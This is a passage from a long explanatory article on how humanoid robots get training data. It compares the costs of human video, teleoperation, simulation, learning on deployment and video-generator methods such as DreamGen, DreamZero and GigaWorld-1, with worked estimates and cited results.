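Filming in homes also raises privacy concerns. Mitchell (2026), in *Los servicios de limpieza de las casas de Nueva York*, compares New York's camera-wearing cleaners to "spies" for AI. Flatmates and visitors may not have had a choice about the filming, unlike the householder who accepted the free cleaning. Shao raises the same concern about coworkers and passers-by. Teleoperation doesn't avoid this problem, because employees of the robot maker 1X can take remote control of its NEO robot in a customer's home.

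If workers and householders start refusing to be filmed, companies will have to pay more or film in staged rooms. Objectways already has a mock three-bedroom house, but a few staged rooms lack the variety that makes home video valuable.

### What would it cost?

Paxton's estimate of 70,000 years of data comes to about 613 million hours. At $50 an hour, that would cost about $31 billion, roughly 50 times what Unitree raised in its share sale. The total depends heavily on the price per hour:

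| Type of data | Price per hour | Cost of 613 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Video or wearable devices, Chinese prices | $15–44 | $9–27 billion |
| Video with detailed processing | $89–119 | $55–73 billion |
| Teleoperation, Chinese prices | $74–148 | $45–91 billion |

The middle row uses figures from an unnamed expert, who told ChinaTalk that an hour of video costs about 100 yuan to record and another 500–700 to prepare for training. 易 found such data on sale for 100–300 yuan, well below the combined 600–800, so the cheaper data has presumably had less processing. If robots need the more heavily processed data, video loses most of its price advantage. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) adds that data made for one customer can be hard to sell to another.

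In *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki calls it unsustainable to rely on people for training data when they cost $40–60 an hour, and sometimes over $100. One reason he gives is that physical objects vary more than words do. Even two plastic cups from the same factory differ in wear and lighting, so a robot needs more examples. But he objects only to using human data by itself, and expects progress from combining it with simulation, internet video and data from robots at work.

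Paxton is more optimistic, and his plan would cost much less than $31 billion. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* uses simulation and human video to reduce the robot data needed to about 6 million hours, which would cost about $300 million at $50 an hour. The plan also needs ten times as much human video, which would add $0.9–2.7 billion at Chinese prices. Several large companies could afford the total of $1.2–3 billion.

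Recording enough hours is harder with teleoperation than with video. Recording 613 million hours in a year would take 560,000 robots, each recording three hours a day. That is about 35 times as many humanoids as the world produced in 2025. JD's 600,000 people could film that much in a year if each recorded 20 hours a week. But Li Zhongyu, a roboticist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 易 that repetitive footage would add little.

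Investors seem to expect spending on this scale. Zheshang Securities, a Chinese broker, forecasts that the market for robot training data will grow from 2.1 billion yuan ($310 million) in 2026 to 174 billion yuan ($26 billion) in 2030. The forecast assumes that demand will grow enormously while prices fall.

Whether $31 billion is too much also depends on how often companies have to spend it and how many robots use the resulting policy. If they pay once, the data costs $3,100 per robot for ten million robots, a small part of the price of most current models, but $310,000 per robot for only 100,000. An article in The Robot Report argues that a robot that needs new human demonstrations for everything unfamiliar is "essentially just a labor system," and that people might as well do the work themselves. EgoScale's shirt-folding result suggests that a new task can require as little as one robot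 demonstration, but people still had to demonstrate the task themselves 100 times.

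## Can robots learn by trial and error, in simulation or at work?

Trial and error in simulation has taught humanoids to walk, but it works much less well for handling objects. In several experiments in 2026, a day or less of practice on real robots raised success on familiar object-handling tasks to about 95% or more, but only after people had taught the robots most of the task.

### Learning to walk in a simulator

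A physics simulator calculates how a virtual robot moves in response to its motors, gravity and whatever it touches. Reinforcement learning in the simulator starts with roughly random movements, which a program scores. Nobody has to demonstrate the movements, and falls do no damage.

Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*, a company post from March 2025, describes thousands of virtual copies of the Figure 02 humanoid walking at once, all controlled by a single policy. Figure rewarded the policy for keeping to the requested speed, saving power, staying stable when pushed, and walking like a person. It added the last reward because a robot that only has to avoid falling may learn an awkward walk. Even at real-time speed, 4,000 copies running for five hours would gather 20,000 hours of experience, or more than two years.

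A simulator is only an approximation, so a policy that suits one virtual robot perfectly may fail on the real one. This loss of performance is the sim-to-real gap. The standard remedy is domain randomization. Figure gave each copy slightly different physical properties and exposed the copies to varied terrain, changes in how the motors responded, slips, trips and shoves. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that does best on average:

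$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[R(\pi, \xi)\right]$$

Here $\xi$ is a random set of conditions, such as the friction of the floor and the mass of a leg, drawn from the distribution $p$, and $R$ is the total reward. If the real friction and mass fall within the simulated range, the real robot is one more variation. Figure ran the policy on ten real robots without further tuning, helped by a feedback loop that corrected the motors' force about a thousand times a second.

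Nearly every humanoid maker now trains walking this way, according to Understanding AI. The start-up Skild gave a policy for four-legged robots the equivalent of 1,000 years of practice, and the policy could still control a robot whose legs engineers had sawn in half. The method takes some engineering skill, though. In *Booster Gym*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) published complete code for humanoid walking because the many implementation details make it hard to move from simulation to real robots.

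### Why hammering a nail is harder

A robot learning to walk gets useful feedback from the start, because staggering for a second scores better than falling at once. But a robot learning to hammer may make millions of attempts without hitting the nail, so training has no success to reinforce.

Suppose the job has four stages (reach the hammer, lift it, line it up, strike), and random movement completes each stage one time in 100. A random attempt then completes all four one time in $100^4$, or 100 million. If the robot earns points for each stage, it can learn them one after another, and it needs only about 100 tries to complete each one by chance.

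Someone has to design these shaped rewards for every task, and a robot can still learn bad habits from them. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a virtual robot couldn't learn to hammer when it was rewarded only for finishing the job. With shaped rewards it learned in 50 hours, but with an awkward grip. With 25 human demonstrations it took about six hours, and its technique was better.

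The awkward grip probably wouldn't have worked on a real robot, because the simulator didn't model friction accurately. Cloth, food and liquids are even harder to simulate. Randomization can compensate for uncertainty about a value, such as how slippery a handle is, but not for physics that the simulator leaves out. For example, varying the weight and colour of simulated shirts won't prepare a robot for a shirt that clings to itself if the simulated ones never do.

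### The Allen Institute's 94,200 virtual scenes

A policy can also learn in simulation without trial and error, by copying a conventional program. The program can do the task because it gets the exact position of every object from the simulator, while the policy has to learn to do the same task from camera images.

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) tried this on a large scale in *MolmoB0T* (2026). For each recording, their software:

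1. put objects into a virtual indoor scene and randomized the lighting, surfaces, friction and camera positions
2. chose a grasp from a precomputed list, after rejecting any that would hit something or that the arm couldn't reach
3. planned and carried out the movement, and started again if the object slipped
4. discarded the recording if the task still failed

The result was 1.7 million recordings totaling 5,704 hours, across 94,200 environments. Each hour of data cost $2–5 in computing, compared with $74–148 for an hour of teleoperation in China.

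The policy, MolmoBot, learned only from these recordings. The researchers tested it on real robots in two kinds of task. The first was picking up everyday objects and putting them in or on containers, for example putting a banana in a bowl. MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2% of 120 trials in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office. Physical Intelligence's $\pi_{0.5}$, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data, succeeded in 39.2%.

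The second was pulling open a door. A version of MolmoBot trained only for doors opened them 78% of the time in simulation but in two of nine real trials. Hardware faults contributed, and nine trials are very few, but the drop is large. Drawers and cabinets were hard even in simulation, where the best policy opened them 25% of the time. The researchers left out tasks that involve fitting parts together or handling cloth, rope, food or liquids, because simulators don't model these well enough. That excludes laundry, most cooking and much assembly work.

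The success with containers is only partly due to simulated data. The researchers also trained a policy with the same design as the older $\pi_0$ on the same simulated data, and it succeeded 46.5% of the time. The 33-point gap between the two policies must therefore come from the model and how it was trained. The data clearly helped too, since the same design did much worse when trained on real recordings.

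Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the project, told Understanding AI that the team had bet on "large amounts of diversity in simulation" to overcome the sim-to-real gap. The team's tests only partly support this approach. With the number of recordings fixed at 50,000, adding environments made little difference, and adding types of object improved results in simulation but not on the real robot. Increasing the number of recordings helped. The tests covered only picking things up, and variety might matter more for harder tasks.

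### Multiplying human demonstrations

Nvidia used simulation to generate more demonstrations from a small number of human ones. For *GR00T N1*, people recorded a few dozen demonstrations by moving their hands in front of a tracking device. Software cut each demonstration into segments involving a single object, such as reaching for a cup and gripping it. It then moved the cup to a new place in the simulator, shifted the recorded hand path by the same amount, joined the segments smoothly, and kept the result only if the virtual robot completed the task.

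NVIDIA's *Building a Synthetic Motion Generation Pipeline for Humanoid Robot Learning* describes generating 780,000 synthetic trajectories, equivalent to 6,500 hours of demonstrations, in 11 hours. It reports that adding them to the real data improved GR00T N1's performance by 40%, but doesn't specify whether that is a relative gain or percentage points. NVIDIA also reports that in another project, a mixture of simulated and real demonstrations gave a success rate 38% higher on average than real data alone, even with 400 real demonstrations.

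Most of the 780,000 trajectories are variations on a few dozen demonstrations, with the objects at different positions on a table. A robot can learn from them to handle a change in an object's position, but not to pick up something that nobody demonstrated. So 6,500 hours of this data are probably much less useful than 6,500 hours of new demonstrations, although they take almost no extra human time to produce.

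### Can variety make up for poor physics?

Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, told Understanding AI that once a model has learned to adapt to enough different simulated settings and robot bodies, it will also adapt to the real world. On this view, the simulator doesn't have to match reality, as long as the policy learns to adjust to how its surroundings behave. The robot with the sawn-off legs is his best evidence, since presumably nobody had simulated that exact damage.

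Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less optimistic. In *Robotics will not get its “GPT moment” by following LLMs*, an interview published by Cheng, AgiBot's chief scientist Luo Jianlan says that a model that relies only on simulation or video will hit a ceiling. Chris Paxton also doubts that simulation alone is enough. In *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* he cites an experiment that turned 10 real demonstrations into 1,000 simulated ones, but he assumes only a tenfold reduction in the real data needed because he doesn't expect the hundredfold ratio to last.

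For rigid objects, Ai2's results show that real data isn't always necessary. No comparable result exists for cloth, liquids and tight fits, so the evidence so far favours the doubters there. The gap may also shrink as simulated objects become more realistic. *RFW-A* (2026) matched real objects with hinges or sliding parts to the most similar of 400,000 virtual ones and adjusted the shapes to fit. Policies transferred better after this adjustment, with 500 simulated demonstrations per task in both cases. *SimFoundry* (2026) builds whole scenes automatically, and its simulated tests also help predict how well a policy will do on a real arm. Another approach replaces the physics equations with a model that has learned from video how objects behave.

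### The deployment loop

Robots that learn at work don't have a sim-to-real gap, because their data comes from the real world. Many companies hope this will start a loop in which more robots collect more data, the data produces better policies, and better policies help sell more robots. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from AgiBot, calls this a "data flywheel".

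In Luo's example, a robot might need a lot of new data for each of the first 20 convenience stores, but by the 100th it should work almost immediately. He would judge that the loop has started once each new site takes less effort to adapt to than the last. He says nobody can yet calculate how much data this would take.

Pathak objects that the loop has a "chicken-and-egg problem". Robots have to be useful before anyone will deploy them widely, and making them useful probably takes a lot of data. Companies therefore need another source of data first.

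### How much does practice help?

AgiBot's *SOP* (2026) connected ten two-armed robots to a shared policy. The robots restocked groceries, folded laundry and assembled boxes, and people took over when a robot was about to fail. A central computer retrained the policy on the robots' attempts and the people's corrections, and periodically sent the robots an updated version. After three hours, the policy succeeded 94–98% of the time on all three kinds of task. In longer runs, it folded laundry and assembled boxes for over 36 hours without getting worse.

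Practice also helped far more per hour than extra demonstrations. On the grocery tasks, adding 80 hours of human demonstrations raised one policy's success rate from 58% to 61%, while three hours of practice raised it from 57% to 80%. Even if four robots practised for the full three hours, the total was only 12 robot-hours. A likely reason is that practice exposes the robot to its own mistakes, which rarely come up in demonstrations by skilled people.

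Adding robots made learning faster, though not in full proportion. The last column below multiplies the number of robots by the time taken.

| Robots | Success after 3 hours | Minutes to reach 80% | Robot-minutes to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 174 | 174 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 127 | 253 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 72 | 287 |

Four robots reached 80% in well under half the time one robot took, but used 65% more total robot time. Their advantage may come partly from variety, because a policy that learns from a single robot can pick up that robot's quirks.

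Wang and colleagues trained one policy on 16 robots and eight tasks, including making tea and mixing cocktails, which take three to five minutes. After a few hours of practice, it averaged a 95% success rate. Amin and colleagues' method more than doubled the work done per hour on some hard tasks. They also had a robot fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assemble boxes that a factory used for packaging.

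The largest experiment, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), used up to 96 wheeled AgiBot humanoids. People first taught the robots each task through demonstrations and corrections, and the robots then practised without further corrections. When a robot failed, software searched all the robots' successful attempts for moments similar to the last three seconds or so before the failure. The policy then trained more often on what the robots had done next in those attempts.

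With practice, average success on five tasks rose from 81% to 97%. Phone packaging, which involves putting a phone and four accessories in a box and closing it, was probably the hardest. Success on that task rose from 79.2% to 98.3% in 120 trials on two robots that were not used in training. The people who taught the policy by steering the robots succeeded 75% of the time.

Two results from the same task show that practice can also make a robot worse. With only eight robots, the policy ended up worse than it started. With 16 robots it reached 86.7%, but this fell to 64.2% when the researchers switched off the search for relevant successes and trained on all successes equally. A robot that just repeats what already works can apparently lose some of its ability to handle difficult moments.

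### Is that enough to start the loop?

These results make it possible to estimate how quickly failures fall as robots practise more. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so going from 16 robots to 96 gave six times the data. Failures in the phone test fell from 16 to 2. In the scaling law that relates errors to data, the exponent is

$$a = \frac{\ln(16/2)}{\ln 6} \approx 1.16$$

At that rate, doubling the data cuts failures by 55%. Sartor and Thompson found a median exponent of 0.217 across robotics experiments, which would mean a cut of only 14%. Two failures are too few for a precise estimate, but even a true failure rate of 5.9%, the top of the 95% confidence range, would give an exponent of 0.45.

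This is encouraging for the loop, because a 14% improvement would hardly persuade anyone to buy a robot, but halving the failures might. However, the estimate comes from one task at similar workstations. Nobody has yet shown that practice on some jobs improves a robot this quickly at others, as a general-purpose humanoid would need.

The experiments also support Pathak's objection. Every policy had learned from human demonstrations before it practised, and in *SOP*, policies that started with more demonstration data also performed better after practice. Practice still needed people, who in the 96-robot experiment judged whether each attempt had succeeded and then reset the scene. Customers won't want to do that, although some jobs need no reset because the next box or shelf arrives anyway.

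The last step in the loop, in which better policies lead to more sales, has not been tested. Most humanoids still go to shows, laboratories and data-collection centres, so few are collecting data from ordinary work.

### Tesla's Optimus Academy

Tesla plans to get around the chicken-and-egg problem by paying for the first robots itself. In October 2026, Elon Musk told investors that the company needed to build 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots and have them practise tasks repeatedly, 易 reports. The Optimus Academy, as Tesla calls it, would combine this real practice with reinforcement learning in simulation, and add to the data Tesla already collects from factory workers, hired demonstrators and internet video. The robots could start practising before Optimus is ready for outside customers.

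If 10,000 robots each ran for 16 hours a day, they would produce

$$10{,}000 \times 16 \times 365 = 58.4 \text{ million hours a year}$$

Twenty thousand robots would produce 117 million hours a year. The smaller fleet would match Generalist's half a million hours in just over three days. In a year, it would slightly exceed the 56 million hours that Paxton estimated before allowing for idle time. That allowance raises his estimate to 613 million hours, which the smaller fleet would take 10.5 years to produce.

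Tesla could probably afford this. At an assumed $30,000 each, 10,000 robots would cost $300 million, about 11% of Tesla's research and development spending in the third quarter of 2026. If the robots last only a year and one attendant paid $20 an hour looks after ten of them, the data would cost about $7 an hour before power, repairs and space. That is less than a tenth of the price of teleoperated data in China.

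Sixteen hours a day is optimistic for current hardware, given charging, overheating and wear. At a third of the planned hours, the robots would still collect about 19 million hours of data a year, far more than any dataset described so far.

### How much of it would be new?

Much of this data would be repetitive. Paxton points out that most robots at work today do the same task in the same place. Ambi's package sorters are an extreme case.

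A formula from statistics gives a feel for the loss. If the hours from one robot resemble one another with correlation $\rho$, then $m$ hours contain about as much information as

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent hours. The formula strictly applies to averages, so it is only an analogy for training a policy, and nobody has measured $\rho$ for robots. With $\rho = 0.01$, a robot's 5,840 hours a year are worth about 98. If all 10,000 robots worked in different places, they would supply about 980,000 independent hours, or 1.7% of the 58 million. Doubling each robot's hours would add less than 1% to that, while doubling the number of places would double it.

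By this reasoning, thousands of robots practising at similar workstations in an academy would add much less variety than the same robots in thousands of homes. Tesla could offset this by changing the objects, lighting and tasks often, though this would take more staff. Luo suggests that robots may need less variety than people assume. He says that data from 10,000 households, combined with other methods, might be enough for 100 million households, but that nobody can prove this yet.

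Repetition is more useful for finding rare failures. If packing a phone takes two and a half minutes, a robot that fails 20.8% of the time makes about five mistakes an hour and can learn from each. At a failure rate of 1.7%, it makes one mistake every two and a half hours, and at 0.1%, one every 42 hours. A single robot would then learn very slowly, but 10,000 robots would together have about 240 failures an hour.

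## How can a video generator control a robot?

A video generator can show a hand opening a drawer, but it outputs pictures, and a robot needs motor commands. Researchers can use a generator to control a robot in four main ways: recover movements from a generated video, train an ordinary policy on generated videos, train one model to predict video and movements together, or use the generator as a simulator. Opening an unfamiliar drawer is a useful test of all four, because the internet has many videos of people opening drawers but nobody has recorded a robot opening that particular one.

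### What a video generator learns

A generator that starts from an image learns a probability distribution over what could happen next:

$$p(o_{t+1:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)$$

Here $o_t$ is the current camera image, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $o_{t+1:t+H}$ are the next $H$ frames. Given a photo of a kitchen and the words "open the top drawer", a good generator gives much higher probability to videos in which a hand pulls the handle than to videos in which the handle melts.

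Most generators produce a video by removing noise in steps. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control*, describe a typical method. Software first compresses a real clip into a smaller array $z_0$. (Each block of 8 × 8 pixels over four frames, or 768 colour values, becomes 16 numbers.) Training mixes this array with random noise $\epsilon$ in some proportion $k$:

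$$z_k = (1-k)\,z_0 + k\,\epsilon$$

The network learns to predict $\epsilon - z_0$, the direction from the clean clip towards the noise. To make a new video, it starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction. Every step runs the whole network, so video generation is slow.

This training involves no motors and needs only clips and captions, so it can use far more data than a robot policy can. In the article *Large Video Planner*, Du (2026), one of the system's developers, argues that these clips still contain information about actions, because a video of someone opening a door shows a plan for opening it.

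But such a video, like the footage from workers' cameras, contains no forces or joint angles. Each method gets this missing information from a different source.

Most of the systems described below started from versions of Wan, an open video generator, so the differences among them come largely from what their developers added.

### Generate a video, then work out the movements

The most direct method has two stages. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, write them as

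$$\hat{o}_{t+1:t+H} \sim p(\cdot \mid o_t, \ell), \qquad a_{t:t+H-1} \sim q(\cdot \mid o_t, \hat{o}_{t+1:t+H})$$

The generator produces a video of the task, and a second model turns the video into actions. The second model is often an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that led from one observation to the next. It learns to do this from recordings of the robot. Because it only has to work out how the arm moved across a few neighbouring frames, it doesn't need to learn what objects such as drawers are for.

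UniPi, from 2023, was an early system of this kind. It generated a video plan and used an inverse dynamics model to recover the robot's actions, according to *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

Large Video Planner, from researchers at MIT, Berkeley and Harvard, can do without the inverse dynamics model. It generates a video of a human hand and tracks the hand. With the drawer, it would work like this:

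1. The robot photographs the drawer, and the generator makes a three-second video of a hand opening it.
2. One program estimates the pose of the hand in each frame.
3. Another estimates depth and camera movement, which stops the hand's estimated position from drifting between frames.
4. Retargeting software converts the human finger positions into angles for the robot's finger joints.
5. A planner finds arm joint angles that put the robot's wrist where the human wrist was.
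6. The robot carries out the whole movement.

The generator trained on 1.4 million short clips, about three quarters showing robots and the rest showing people. Chen and colleagues changed the speed of the robot clips so that each task took as long as it would take a person. They also removed clips in which the robot failed. Training took about 14 days on 128 of Nvidia's H100 processors.

To test the videos, the researchers asked outsiders to photograph everyday scenes and propose tasks, and kept 100 of the harder tasks, such as opening a gate. Human judges decided that 59% of the generated videos showed the task completed with plausible motion, compared with 39% for the original Wan model. They rated 44% flawless, compared with about 21% for Wan.

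Real robots did less well with drawers. An arm with a two-fingered gripper opened a drawer in two of ten attempts. The policy $\pi_0$ managed one and another policy, OpenVLA, none, though neither had any extra training for the test. A difference of one drawer is too small to matter, but the system also pressed a button in four of ten attempts, and the other two never did. A humanoid with fingered hands opened a door in six of ten attempts and wiped a table in eight. These results are respectable for tasks that nobody had demonstrated on those robots, but they aren't good enough for paid work.

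The robot follows the plan without checking it, so if the depth estimate is two centimetres out, the fingers close in front of the handle and the arm pulls back anyway. Errors in hand tracking can also make a good plan fail, and a two-fingered gripper can't copy everything a hand does.

When the generated video shows a robot instead of a person, the robot's arm may bend or stretch in ways a real one can't, or jump between frames. An inverse dynamics model then produces jerky commands. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem with a method called EVA. They trained Large Video Planner further on recordings of the target robot, then used reinforcement learning, which didn't require a robot to move. The inverse dynamics model converted each generated video into joint commands, and the generator received a lower reward if those commands were jerky or exceeded the robot's limits on speed and acceleration.

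Training with this reward raised the share of videos in which people judged the arm's movement plausible from about 71% to 91%. When a simulated robot carried out plans for the same 21 tasks, its success rate rose only from 46% to 52%, even though it made a new plan from fresh camera images after each short burst of movement. Judges had rated 84% of the improved videos perfect, with the task completed, which means that many plans evidently look right but still fail. The reward covers only the arm's motion, so it can't teach the generator whether a grip on a handle would hold.

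### Use generated videos as training data

The generator can produce examples in advance for an ordinary policy to learn from, so the generator doesn't have to run while the robot works. *DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Nvidia, did this in four stages.

To **adapt the generator to the robot**, people teleoperate the robot and train the generator on the videos until it can show that robot moving realistically. The researchers trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged so that the generator would keep what it had learned from internet video. When they asked Wan 2.1 for videos of a humanoid performing unfamiliar actions, an AI judge found that the model followed none of the instructions before this training and 72% of them afterwards.

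A person photographs a scene and writes an instruction, such as "open the drawer". The generator then produces many different videos of the robot carrying out the instruction.

An inverse dynamics model can label the movements in a video. It takes two frames, predicts the sequence of actions between them, then moves forward one step and repeats this until the end of the video. A separate model can instead infer an abstract code for the change between frames, which requires no action recordings from the target robot, but Jang and colleagues mostly used the inverse dynamics model.

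Each generated frame is now paired with a movement, so the researchers can train the policy by imitation, as they would with teleoperation data. The videos contain no readings from the robot's joints, so they set those inputs to zero.

The main experiment started with 2,884 recordings of a GR1 humanoid picking things up and putting them down in one room while people steered it. The researchers trained both the video generator and the inverse dynamics model on these recordings. They then generated 50 videos for each new task and trained a policy only on these videos. The robot performed 22 behaviours that nobody had demonstrated with it, including ironing, pouring and opening a microwave.

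The table compares these policies with one trained only on the pick-and-place recordings. The scores include partial credit on some tasks. For example, lifting the bottle earned half the marks for pouring water.

| Task | Pick-and-place recordings only | Generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 0% | 23% |
| Open a laptop | 0% | 45% |
| Close a lunchbox | 0% | 10% |
| Water flowers | 50% | 95% |
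| Average of 14 new behaviours, familiar room | 11% | 43% |
| Average of 13 tasks, new places | 0% | 28.5% |

The microwave task is the closest to opening a drawer, and 23% is a low score. The result is still striking because the information about how a microwave door swings must have come from the video generator. The inverse dynamics model could label the actions in the video because reaching, gripping and pulling back look much the same whether the robot is moving a cup or a door.

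The "new places" were not entirely new, since the researchers had photographed them to start the generated videos. Even if no operator had ever used the robot on a particular drawer, someone would still have to photograph that drawer, or the policy would have to handle it after training on generated videos of other drawers.

Generated videos also helped when 10 to 25 real demonstrations were available per task, raising the average success rate from 37% to 46% on the humanoid and from 23% to 37% on a larger robot arm. In a simulated kitchen, each doubling of the number of generated examples improved performance by roughly the same amount, up to 240,000 examples.

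NVIDIA's summary of the project, *DreamGen* (2025), presents this as a switch from scaling up teleoperation to scaling up computing. Generating the 240,000 examples took 54 hours on 1,500 L40 processors, which is 81,000 processor-hours, or about 20 processor-minutes per example. If a processor costs $1 an hour and an example lasts 15 seconds (both assumptions), an hour of generated data costs about $81, no cheaper than teleoperation in China. Faster generators will lower this cost. A single drawer also requires little computing, because 50 examples at the same rate take about 17 processor-hours, which one machine with several processors could finish overnight.

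### Predict video and movements together

Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter world action model from Nvidia. With the robot's joint readings written as $q$, it learns

$$p(o', a \mid o, \ell, q) = p(o' \mid o, \ell, q)\; p(a \mid o', o, q)$$

where $o$ is what the cameras have recorded so far, $o'$ is the next stretch of video and $a$ is the movements that go with it. The first factor on the right is a video generator, and the second is an inverse dynamics model. Mathematically this is the same split as in UniPi, but a single network learns both parts, so errors in the movements also affect how it learns to predict video. Ye and colleagues believe this keeps the two in closer agreement.

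To open the drawer, DreamZero uses the camera views, the instruction and the joint readings. It removes noise from 1.6 seconds of video and 48 movements together, and the robot starts making the movements. Before the next prediction, real camera frames replace the generated ones in the model's memory. If the drawer sticks halfway, the next prediction starts from a half-open drawer, whereas Large Video Planner would keep following its original plan.

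The training data came from AgiBot's G1, a two-armed robot on a mobile base (not to be confused with Unitree's G1). Operators recorded about 500 hours in 22 places, including homes, restaurants and supermarkets, doing many different useful tasks instead of repeating a few. In a smaller comparison on simple pick-and-place tasks, training on varied data gave a score of 50%, compared with 33% for the same amount of repetitive data.

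Ye and colleagues tested the robot in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects. On tasks that were in the training data, the robot completed an average of 62% of each task with DreamZero, compared with 27% with the best vision-language-action model. On ten tasks that weren't in the training data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the averages were 40% and 16%. DreamZero did best at taking a hat off a mannequin, at 86%.

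These scores measure progress, but a half-finished task may be worth nothing to an employer. Tests on a single robot arm also counted completed attempts. On 20 tasks with actions that weren't in the training data, DreamZero averaged 49% progress but finished only nine of 40 attempts. The two vision-language-action models finished five and three.

Most of DreamZero's failures began in the predicted video, which the robot then followed. If the video shows the robot pushing a drawer it should pull, the robot pushes it. An engineer can watch the video to find out what went wrong, which is hard to do with a policy that outputs only movements. DreamZero also struggles with tasks that need accuracy to less than a centimetre, such as inserting a key.

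In one of two tests of transferring skills between robot bodies, the researchers gave DreamZero videos of nine unfamiliar tasks without any movement data. Its score on those tasks rose from 38% to 55% with 20 minutes of video from another two-armed robot, called YAM, and to 54% with 12 minutes of video of people. These gains could be chance, because they are only about 1.2 to 1.4 times their standard errors (treating the trials as independent). If they are real, a few minutes of filming would be very valuable.

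In the other test, Ye and colleagues adapted DreamZero to control the YAM robot. After training on 30 minutes of recordings from that robot, the model could follow instructions involving objects it had never handled, such as a pumpkin and a teddy bear. The researchers suggest that this took so little data because the model only had to learn how the new arms produce the movements in the video. The switch was easy, though, because both robots have two arms with simple grippers. The researchers expect that a humanoid hand, which has many more joints, will need more data, but that its resemblance to the human hands in existing videos will partly make up for this.

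*Action Images* (Zhen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) links video and movement even more closely by drawing the movements as pictures. Seven numbers describe the position, rotation and grip of a robot hand. The software turns these into three points in space, draws the points as coloured spots in each camera view, and uses the background colour to show the grip. A video generator can then predict the spots like any other moving object, and simple geometry turns them back into seven numbers.

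During training, the software hides different parts of each recording. When it hides both the future video and the spots, the model learns to act as a policy. When it hides only the spots, the model learns to label video with movements, as an inverse dynamics model does. When it hides only the future video, the model learns to show what a given movement would do, as a simulator does.

### Use the generator as a simulator

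A learned simulator takes the robot's actions as an input and predicts the pictures that follow:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1:t+H} \sim M(\cdot \mid o_{\le t},\, s_{\le t},\, a_{\le t},\, \ell)$$

Here $s$ is the robot's state, such as its joint positions. The policy receives a camera image and chooses a movement, the simulator generates the frames that would result, and the policy uses those frames to choose its next movement. For a physics-based simulator, someone would have to build a 3D model of the drawer and specify its friction, but this simulator can start from one photo.

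The main attraction is that testing takes less human work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of OpenVLA that took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials, or 2.4 minutes each. Distinguishing a policy that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time takes roughly 200 trials of each by the usual statistical standard. At 2.4 minutes per trial, one comparison would take 16 hours, and developers have many versions to compare.

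GigaWorld-1, from the company GigaAI and Tsinghua University, comes in versions with 1.3 and 5 billion parameters. It was trained on nearly 13,000 hours of video, of which about 9,300 show robots, 2,400 show people's hands and 1,300 come from internet and physics videos. The training data also included recordings of policies failing. Large Video Planner discarded failures, which makes sense for a planner because it should only show how to succeed. A simulator needs them, because if it is trained only on videos of drawers opening, it will show the drawer opening even when the policy would fail to open it.

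A bigger danger is that the generator ignores the commands and shows whatever usually happens. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, a survey, note that a convincing video is of little use for control if it doesn't follow the robot's actions. The way the commands enter the network makes a large difference. Ma and colleagues scored how closely the arm in the video followed the real path, with higher scores better:

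| How the commands enter the generator | Path score |
|---|---|
| no commands | 0.158 |
| as separate inputs that the network can consult | 0.162 |
| through an added network that processes them as images | 0.257 |
| as images stacked directly on the video data | 0.353 |

The best method draws the future position of the robot's hand onto a map aligned with the head camera's image. Wrist cameras move with the arm, so their maps record the direction each pixel points. This lets the generator distinguish the camera's own movement from that of an object, such as a drawer.

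Predictions also drift, because each generated clip becomes the starting point for the next. After half a minute, the drawer may have changed colour or merged with its neighbour. DreamZero avoids this by taking in real camera images, but a simulator has none after the first. GigaWorld-1 always keeps the first frame in memory, along with a summary of recent and older frames. In a comparison on the smaller generator, video made with this memory was closer to the real video at 32–40 seconds than video made without it was in the first eight seconds.

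Ma and colleagues then ran policies inside the simulator on four tasks, such as putting a banana in a basket and folding a box, and compared the results with real robots' results. GigaWorld-1's success rates were closer to the real ones than those of three competing models, which often predicted success when the real robot failed. But the widely quoted 14.9% improvement over Wan 2.2 is an average of six automatic measures of the video, including image quality, and doesn't directly measure how well the simulator predicts success. Some such measures are misleading. Models that scored higher for background steadiness tended to be worse at predicting real results, since a video in which nothing moves gets a perfect score.

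Contact remains the hardest part. If a policy closes the gripper a centimetre short of a drawer handle, the real gripper comes away empty, but a generated video may show the drawer opening anyway, because in most of the training clips a drawer opens when a hand pulls back from it. Ma and colleagues say that reducing this bias toward showing success after failed contact still needs work.

A simulator's accuracy matters even more for training than for testing. Hou and colleagues describe a shift towards learned simulators for reinforcement learning, which would let a policy practise without wearing out a robot or needing someone to close the drawer after each attempt. But if the simulated drawer opens when the gripper misses, the policy will learn that it doesn't need to grip the handle. GigaWorld-1's experiments cover only testing.

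### Can the model keep up with the robot?

A model that takes $L$ seconds per prediction can make $1/L$ decisions a second, so one that takes 125 milliseconds can make eight. If a prediction takes 6.5 seconds, a drawer could stick, come loose and fall out before the robot responds.

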